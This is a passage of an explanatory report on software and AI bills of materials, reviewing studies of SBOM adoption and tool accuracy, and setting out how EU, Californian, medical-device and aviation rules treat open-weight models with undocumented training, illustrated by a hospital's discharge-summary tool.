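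Makers of medical devices have a firmer duty. Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to market such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The maker of a hospital's networked infusion pumps would have to provide one. But if the hospital builds a tool from a downloaded model just to draft summaries for doctors to check, that tool might not count as a medical device.

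The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and meet most of the act's other requirements from 11 December 2027. The later requirements include compiling a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components it uses directly. Authorities can ask to see the SBOM, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it.

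A list of top-level dependencies could easily leave out a component like Log4j, which was often included inside other packages. To find it, a customer would have to get an SBOM for each listed package, and another for each package inside those. The customer couldn't trace the dependencies of any package whose developer hadn't published one.

### How many SBOMs people publish

Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Wild SBOMs*, searched Software Heritage, an archive of more than 324 million public code repositories. They found 78,612 different SBOM files, with copies in about 94.6 million repositories.

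SBOMs are far less common than the second figure suggests. The average file appeared in about 1,600 repositories, so most of these SBOMs must be copies. A developer who copies a project to work on it separately also copies its SBOM, which may soon no longer match the new version. Other files may be test examples for SBOM software rather than records of a real product.

Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, tried to exclude such files. They examined 26,823 repositories, nearly all chosen for their popularity, and looked for SBOMs that developers had made to manage security, licences or dependencies. They found such SBOMs in only 152 repositories, about 0.6%. They also searched the files attached to each project's latest release, which Soeiro and colleagues had missed.

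*Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share in the main public registry for Java packages. Of the 1,445,910 releases sampled, 7,290 (0.5%) had an SBOM. The sample goes back to 2004, but almost all the SBOMs are recent. The number of releases with one rose from 17 in 2021 to 1,384 in 2022 and 2,575 in 2023. In the first eight months of 2024 it reached 3,306, about 1.9% of the releases sampled from that year.

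Gamage and colleagues think the 2021 executive order significantly influenced this growth. The timing fits, although convenient software probably helped too. A single add-on for Maven, a common tool for building Java programs, produced 13,527 of the 14,071 SBOM files in their collection. Once a project sets up such an add-on, every new release can include an SBOM with little extra work.

Public counts also miss SBOMs that companies share privately. A supplier may send one to a customer under a confidentiality agreement, or keep it until an authority asks for it. GitHub can generate an SBOM on request, so a developer may see no reason to store one with the code. The low counts therefore show that few open-source projects publish SBOMs, but not how many companies have them.

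Surveys are a better guide to private use, but their results depend on what respondents count as having an SBOM. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and reported several such surveys. In a Linux Foundation survey, 90% of organisations had started using SBOMs or were planning to, but only 18% reported using them throughout. In another survey, 31 of 138 practitioners used SBOMs they had received, and 20 of those 31 did so every week. Practitioners also worried that SBOMs could reveal confidential information, which is one reason to share them privately or not at all.

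### Why tools disagree about the same program

Most people compile SBOMs with automated tools. Wang and colleagues ran six popular ones on 3,287 GitHub repositories written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python. For each pair of tools, they measured how far the two lists of packages agreed:

agreement = packages that match / packages in the longer list

If one tool lists 40 packages, another lists 100, and 10 of them match, the agreement is 10%. The average agreement across all pairs of tools was 7.84% for C and C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer versions of the tools a year later, in October 2025, the averages fell to 6.77%, 8.70% and 8.42%.

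Leaving ScanCode out of the first experiment raises the average agreement for Java only to about 16%. ScanCode brought down every pair it belonged to because its results matched almost nothing the other tools found, and in a separate test on Python projects it often listed only the project itself. The best pair of tools for Java agreed on 63.9% of packages, so a company's choice of tool could greatly change what it thinks is in its software.

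Disagreement doesn't show which tool is right, so Wang and colleagues also compiled lists by hand for 100 Python projects. The most accurate tool found 58.5% of the packages on these lists, and it produced usable results for only 36 of the projects. Suppose a security team thinks there is a 30% chance that a product contains a faulty package. If the SBOM comes from a tool that finds 58.5% of packages, and the faulty one isn't listed, the chance that the product contains it is still

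(0.3 × 0.415) / (0.3 × 0.415 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

or 15%. The team would still have to search the product itself.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) found that much of the trouble comes from the files people give the tools. Many projects have a file that names only the packages they use directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. A tool that reads this file must work out which versions the developer installed and which other packages came with them. A lock file already lists both, because the software that installs the packages writes it.

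The requirements file for Gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library, names 15 packages, but the two tools that Zhou and colleagues tested, Syft and Trivy, detected only the five with an exact version. When the researchers created a lock file from the same requirements, both tools listed 32 packages. The tools also agreed perfectly on the existing lock files tested from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, after the researchers had removed some differences in how the tools wrote version numbers.

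Zhou and colleagues also report 100% accuracy, but they used the lock files as the correct answers. Their result shows that tools can copy a lock file accurately, not that the file lists everything in a program, and they did not study code that developers paste in from other projects. Creating a missing lock file afterwards can also be hard. An automated attempt succeeded for 96.4% of the Rust projects that lacked one, but for only 19.1% of the Python projects, mainly because Python developers use so many build systems.

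The comparison matters for weights because all these tools had the source code and still did badly when they had to reconstruct a list of components from incomplete information. They did well when they could read a record that another program had made during installation. Source code names many of its components in plain text, which weights never do.

### Complete forms with missing information

All six tools that Wang and colleagues tested filled in every field the SBOM formats require. CycloneDX requires only two, the format's name and version, and neither describes the software. The tools did much worse on fields that a customer might need. For Python projects, between 1% and 51% of packages had a licence listed, depending on the tool. Wang and colleagues call the perfect scores on required fields an "illusion of completeness".

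Bhuiyan and colleagues found the same pattern in SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically. They collected 10,000 of them, 1,000 for each of ten programming languages. None met NTIA's minimum requirements, because GitHub never named a component's supplier. Otherwise the SBOMs were fairly complete. All of them gave a name and a unique identifier for every top-level dependency, though the share that also gave each one's version ranged from 98.8% for Swift projects to 29.9% for Python.

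When GitHub doesn't know a package's version, it also omits all of that package's dependencies from the list. Every indirect dependency that did appear in the lists had a version, but the lists were incomplete. If a faulty component were among the omitted packages, a search would find no trace of it.

### Alerts about code that never runs

Security teams feed SBOMs into scanners, which compare each package and version with databases of known flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested this step with accurate SBOMs, so that errors in the lists would not affect the result. They ran two popular scanners on 16 projects and checked every alert against the source code.

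The scanners raised 113 alerts. The researchers confirmed nine as real flaws, and the other 104, or 92%, were false alarms. Twelve of the 16 projects had no confirmed flaw. Someone working through the alerts would have had to check an average of about 13 to find each real flaw.

Most of the false alarms were about code that the program never used. In one project, the scanners raised ten alerts about activesupport, a large Ruby library. Almost all concerned attacks through web requests, but the project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable parts. The SBOM correctly listed the package but did not record how the project used it.

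Zhou and colleagues then checked whether each program called the functions that contained the flaws. This reduced the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine real ones. They automated a similar check for 12 Go projects and cut 121 alerts to 31. The automation worked for Go because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most other databases include them only in ordinary text, if at all.

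Sixteen projects are too few to show that 92% of all alerts are false. The researchers also chose mostly projects with a typical number of alerts for their language, so a large commercial product could have a very different rate. An alert about unused code can become a real problem if a developer later uses that code. But a team with limited time still has to decide which alerts to investigate first, and a list of components alone doesn't help with that.

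Software makers can add this information in a VEX statement, a companion to the SBOM that records whether a known flaw affects a product. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating the answer. The maker still has to do the analysis, and the customer still has to trust it.

### Do SBOMs shorten incident response?

The main promise of SBOMs is that an organisation can find a faulty component within minutes instead of weeks. Novikov and colleagues write that organisations with an SBOM could quickly identify whether they used the vulnerable version of Log4j. This was possible in principle, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard of no organisation that had done this.

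The research since then offers little evidence of faster responses. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 45% of the studies they reviewed discussed using SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities, more than any other purpose. Many of these studies asserted the benefit without describing a working system. In one study, 17 experts rated the usefulness of SBOMs against supply-chain attacks at an average of 4.2 out of 5, but this measures the experts' confidence rather than time saved.

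Better evidence would come from comparing how long similar organisations with and without SBOMs took to find the same faulty package. Even then, the organisations with good SBOMs might respond faster because they also have larger security teams and better records in general. The same problem applies to the Board's finding that the best responders to Log4Shell already knew where they used Log4j.

The evidence that SBOMs help is weak, but this does not show that they are useless, because few organisations had good ones during the incidents that researchers have studied. The case for SBOMs still rests mostly on the reasonable argument that searching a list is faster than searching thousands of programs, which depends on the list being accurate.

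### Extending the list to models

Both main SBOM formats can also hold an AIBOM. CycloneDX lets a publisher list a model as a component and attach a model card to it. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. Developers have been slow to adopt version 3.0, and none of the 336 SPDX files that Novikov and colleagues collected in 2025 used it.

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain. It developed the guidance between August 2025 and February 2026. The group reasons that AI systems are software, so its minimum elements add to an ordinary SBOM rather than replace it. CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, an SBOM for AI should include information on models, datasets, software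 components, providers and licences.

The guidance is voluntary, although following it may help companies meet some binding obligations under other laws (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency expects to adapt it as AI changes (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The elements in the general guidance that CISA and its partners published in July apply to all software, but AI systems may need more (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

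An AIBOM could give the hospital a machine-searchable list of the small company's model, the laboratory's base model, any teacher model and each training dataset. That would answer the hospital's question about ancestry and part of its question about data. If a dataset or base model later proved faulty, the hospital could look it up, just as a security team looks up a faulty package. This works only if the entries contain that information.

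### AIBOMs for 97,940 models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of that information is available on Hugging Face. They started with nearly three million models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads and a usable AIBOM. They generated the AIBOMs with a free OWASP tool that collects what it can find in a model's files, model card and links.

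The tool also scores each AIBOM out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and awards points in each:

points = weight × (fields present / fields in the category)

The average score was 54.31, which could be read as saying that the typical AIBOM is about half complete. Erfan and colleagues also report averages by category, which show where those points came from.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Points |
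|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool then deducts 5% to 25% if too many important fields are missing. The average of 54.31 is slightly less than 5% below 57.00, so most models probably received only the smallest penalty.

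Every model earned the 20 points for required fields, because the tool itself fills in details such as the name of the format and a serial number. It can also easily supply the model's name and a link to its page. A model that scored zero for model-card documentation and average in the other four categories would still get 51.15 points before penalties. The model-card category, which contains most of what a hospital needs to know about safety, contributed only about a tenth of the average total.

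Even this category includes technical details with little bearing on safety, such as the model's vocabulary size, which was present for 59% of models. By comparison, training datasets were present for 39.35%, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Nearly every AIBOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

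Some gaps may be due to the tool rather than the publishers. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics were empty for all 97,940 models. This is unlikely to reflect what publishers wrote, since Chakraborti and colleagues had found that some publishers on Hugging Face do document evaluations. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in the tool may affect which fields appear. When a field in a generated AIBOM is empty, the hospital should therefore check the model card rather than assume that the publisher disclosed nothing.

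Publishers' habits also matter, because the same tool found much more information for some models than for others. When a model had both a linked research paper and a named dataset, 49.04% of AIBOMs included technical limitations, compared with 7.16% when it had neither. Among models with no linked paper, named dataset or licence, only 1.33% had a safety-risk assessment. A hospital choosing between unfamiliar models could treat a linked paper and a named dataset as a rough sign that more documentation exists, but not that the model is safe.

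The highest score was 68.7, which 269 models shared. The examples Erfan and colleagues list include two medical model families, BioMistral and MedGemma. Many of the top scorers were copies converted to a different format, often with weights stored at lower precision. People who convert a model may well copy its original documentation, in which case a high score could rest on tests that nobody has repeated on the converted version.

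### Records made during training

The OWASP tool runs after the model is finished, so it can only compile what the publisher has disclosed. If the small company never mentioned its teacher model or its dosing tables, a generated AIBOM would omit them too. It might still help the hospital by gathering scattered information and making the gaps easier to see.

Other projects create the record while the model is being trained, much as a lock file records packages during installation. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AIBOM recording the datasets, the computing environment and file hashes, along with attestations that others can check. Laminator uses hardware security features to support claims about a model, so that readers don't have to rely only on the trainer's word.

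Such a record would be useful if somebody later discovered that a dosing table was wrong, although, like any attestation, it would not reveal the error itself. The small company could publish the hash of the faulty dataset, and every customer could check whether it appeared in the AIBOM for their model. If it did, the hospital could stop using the model the same day. But the company would have to run the recording software before it started training, and neither the hospital nor a platform can do that for it afterwards.

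## Where law and safety standards accept openness in place of documentation

Unlike a hospital, a legislature can require a company to keep records while it trains a model. The European Union and California require some developers to disclose how they trained their models, though the EU excuses many open-weight developers from part of that duty. Safety standards for medical devices and aircraft take a different approach to components with missing records. Rules like these show what lawmakers and engineers judged acceptable after weighing costs and risks. They aren't evidence that the resulting products are safe, which would require data on how often they fail.

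### What Article 53 requires

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that threshold. Whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its provider, even if they give it away.

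The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Unless an exemption applies, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
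- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the documentation for the authorities must contain, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the provider obtained and selected the data, what it did to detect unsuitable sources, and how much computing power it used. *Annex XII*, from the European Commission, has a shorter list for integrators. Most of its eleven items are practical, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and input formats. The last covers the data used for training, testing and validation, including where they came from and how the provider curated them.

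Annex XII doesn't mention evaluation results. Annex XI requires a detailed account of evaluation methods and results only when a model poses "systemic risk", and that account goes to the authorities. An integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some test results, but the Act gives integrators no explicit right to them.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel through which integrators can report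 problems.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53 exempts providers of some open models from preparing technical documentation and informing integrators. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. Qualifying providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

The reasons for the exemption are in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Recital 102 states that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that a model should count as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption is therefore based partly on the idea that publishing a model provides some of the information that documentation would.

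The Act itself limits that idea, since open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The experiments on membership inference and forging support this judgement, because weights proved to be poor evidence of which individual texts a developer used.

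The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must list the main datasets and, for scraped web pages, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also identify any models on the market that generated synthetic training data. A truthful summary would therefore name a teacher model, which lineage tests often can't detect. But it would not list individual documents, so it would not reveal a faulty dosing table.

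An exempt release should still give an integrator most of the items in Annex XII. Under the guidelines, the public usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. The architecture and licence are public too. The integrator mainly loses the account of where the data came from and how the provider curated them, which the public summary only partly replaces. The buyer of a closed model has a right to somewhat more information about the data, but no clearer right to safety test results.

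### Which models qualify

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a licence is not "free and open-source" if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so a Llama model can be free to download and still fall outside the exemption. A licence may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

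The provider must not make money from access to the model either. The European Commission's *Recital 103* excludes components that a provider sells or monetises in other ways, such as through paid support or the use of personal data. Under the guidelines, optional paid support is acceptable, but support that users must buy to make the model work is not. Putting a model on a public repository does not count as monetisation.

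Many popular models would meet the licence condition. Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The number of exempt models may be lower, because some of the 307 may be too small or specialised to be general-purpose, and others may fail a different condition.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

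FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the estimate counts only the active ones. A model with 104 billion active parameters, as Kimi K3.1 Pro has, would pass the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Exempt open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
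| Information for integrators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this exemption in place. It mainly simplified and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which matter to the hospital for a different reason.

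### What the hospital must be told

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and the laboratory's base model has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula above. The model is general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk. If its licence qualifies, the laboratory must publish the training summary and the usage information, but need not give the hospital anything else.

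The small company probably has no duties under Article 53. The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Three passes over a billion tokens of medical text would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of the original training. To become a provider, the company would have to train on about five trillion tokens.

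If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the laboratory used, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model. The company would still be far below that threshold. Even if it became a provider, its duties would cover only its own changes and the data it added.

The Commission set a high threshold so that minor modifications would not bring heavy obligations, and because a large amount of added training is more likely to change a model significantly. In the hospital's case, however, computing power is a poor measure of danger. The faulty dosing tables are in the small company's data, and a few thousand wrong examples could matter more to a patient than trillions of ordinary web pages. Article 53 does not require anyone to mention the tables, although the laboratory must summarise the web pages.

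The rules for high-risk systems could fill this gap if they applied. A company that builds a high-risk system must document how it developed the system, including any use of others' pretrained models. If the hospital built the drafting tool itself, it might be the tool's provider and have to write that documentation. AI in a medical device can be high-risk, but RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, fall outside the category. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

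The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that, under the amended Article 25, the original provider of a high-risk system must cooperate with another provider who modifies or integrates it. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required component suppliers to agree in writing on the information they would give the maker of a high-risk system. It exempted open-source components from this requirement, except for general-purpose models. A hospital that downloads a model file may still find no one willing to sign such an agreement.

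All this depends on whether the drafting tool is a medical device. In Great Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) has published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which covers tools that turn clinical conversations and records into documents. One example is nearly identical to the hospital's tool. It drafts a discharge summary from a patient's records for a clinician to review and edit, and the MHRA concludes that it is not a medical device because its purpose is administrative.

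Such a tool would become a device if it suggested diagnoses or ordered tests without a clinician's approval. The MHRA also describes a tool that only summarises conversations but becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Classification depends on the intended purpose, not on how likely the software is to leave out an allergy, so a device and a non-device could have the same weights and lack the same training records.

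EU law is less settled. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)* notes that the guidance doesn't cover Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law, and suggests that the exclusion may reflect uncertainty about how the EU will treat these tools. If the EU agreed with the MHRA, the hospital's tool would avoid the high-risk rules for medical devices.

Responsibility would then fall largely on the hospital. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells hospital boards to make sure users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it, and local clinical safety processes support the tool. It also says they should understand what a product is meant to do and can do. Neither the MHRA's classification nor these instructions would require the laboratory or the small company to send the hospital a training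 record.

### Arguments over the exemption

One argument for the exemption is that a developer who gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay for lawyers and paperwork, and might not publish it if the duties were too heavy. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition that open source contributes to research, innovation and growth, but warns that the exemptions are not "blank cheques".

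This argument is strongest for volunteers and small companies, but the exemption covers developers of any size if their model has a suitable licence and poses no systemic risk. Lawmakers could also reduce the burden by requiring less documentation from small developers. Annex XI already adjusts its requirements to a model's size and risk.

A second argument is that outsiders can examine an open model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But the exemption requires only that people be able to test the model, not that anyone has.

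Critics object that the law rewards developers for publishing the part of a model that is hardest to interpret. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, writing when the Act was nearly final, warned that a company could gain the benefits of openness by releasing only its weights under an approved licence. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the movement's label and helped weaken its standards. They also predicted that companies would lobby over what counts as a "sufficiently detailed" summary, because so much would depend on the definition.

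No study has shown that the exemption made developers disclose less. IBM publishes Granite under an open licence and still documents it thoroughly, so the exemption doesn't prevent good documentation. But it does remove a legal reason to provide it, which leaves the integrator to deal with any missing information. The hospital, for example, is responsible for its discharge summaries even if the developer had no duty to answer its questions.

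### California's training-data law

California makes no exception for open models in AB 2013, its law on training-data transparency, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. This applies to both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets.

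The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The requirement has no minimum threshold for computing power. A company that fine-tunes a system also counts as a developer if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs.

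This would cover the small company's medical data, which Article 53 probably doesn't. The hospital could learn whether those data included personal information and who had supplied them. It couldn't determine from the summary whether the doses were right, but its pharmacists might find a source listed there that they knew was out of date.

The law refers to systems and services rather than models, and it doesn't spell out how it applies to a weights file on its own. It also covers only developers of systems for "members of the public", which it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff. A company that posts its model for anyone to download has a weaker claim to that exclusion than one that supplies a tool only to hospital doctors. The law might therefore not cover a product that an integrator buys from the second kind of company.

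California's separate law on frontier AI wouldn't help the hospital either. Chae and colleagues point out that it mainly covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices have long used software whose development they can't document. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, as well as older software without adequate development records. An open-weight model from a hosting platform would fit the definition.

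The standard allows SOUP but requires extra work that depends on how much harm the software could do. Under the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and considers what could happen, taking account of safeguards outside the software, such as a doctor's review. Software belongs to class A if its failure can't lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and class C if it is death or serious injury.

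| Requirement for SOUP | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record its name, maker and exact version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan how to handle its updates, fixes and obsolescence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specify what it must do and what it needs to run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check any published list of its known faults | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify any separation from other software needed to control risk | No | No | Yes |

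After testing 3,000 drafts without finding a dangerous error, the hospital could say only that the rate of such errors was probably below 0.1%. IEC 62304 avoids this problem by assuming that the software will fail. To choose a lower safety class, a manufacturer has to show that something else would prevent the harm, however rare it believes failures are.

The hospital could follow the same reasoning even if its tool is not a medical device. It could write a simple program, separate from the model, that compares every drug and dose in a draft with the hospital's prescription record and blocks the draft if any differ. This would catch a doubled dose whether it came from a faulty table, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, so the hospital would not need to know the cause. A similar program could check that every recorded allergy appears in the draft.

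Containment works less well for failures that nobody anticipated or that a program can't easily detect. A draft might list every drug correctly but describe a suspected cancer as a minor finding. A doctor would have to catch the error, but may read less carefully after approving hundreds of correct drafts. With a training or evaluation record, the hospital could learn about faults it hadn't thought to guard against.

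Open weights make some of these requirements easier to meet. The hospital can keep the exact file it tested, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it without warning. Checking for known faults is harder because few developers publish a list of them. If the hospital finds no list, the model may still have faults that nobody recorded.

### Pretrained models in devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to off-the-shelf software, meaning software whose life cycle the device manufacturer does not fully control. Its 2023 guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the software, assess its risks and test it in the device. If a failure could cause death or serious injury, the FDA also recommends auditing how the developer designed and built the software. If an audit is impossible and the remaining risk is high, the FDA warns that the software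 may not be suitable.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a manufacturer who used a pretrained model specify the pretraining dataset and how it obtained the model. A manufacturer that built on Kimi K3.1 Pro could say where it downloaded the model but, even with the published weights, couldn't name the pretraining datasets. The guidance is not binding, so the manufacturer could propose other evidence, but it would have to persuade the FDA that the evidence was good enough.

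Aviation authorities have an even stronger reason to ask for development records. For large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They therefore rely heavily on evidence of how a company specified, built and checked its software.

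A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It allows a company to reuse a trained model after assessing whether the model's original purpose and operating conditions match the new ones, whether it performs well enough, and whether adequate technical documentation is available. If the company buys a ready-made model, it should also identify functions that the aircraft doesn't need and arrange to deactivate them.

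That last step would be difficult with a general-purpose language model. A programmer can disconnect an unused part of an ordinary program, but a language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a programmer can't simply switch off its ability to write poetry or give medical advice. The concept paper doesn't forbid a model with incomplete records, but the company would have to provide other evidence to fill the gap, even if the model's weights were public. EASA followed the paper in November 2025 with a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.
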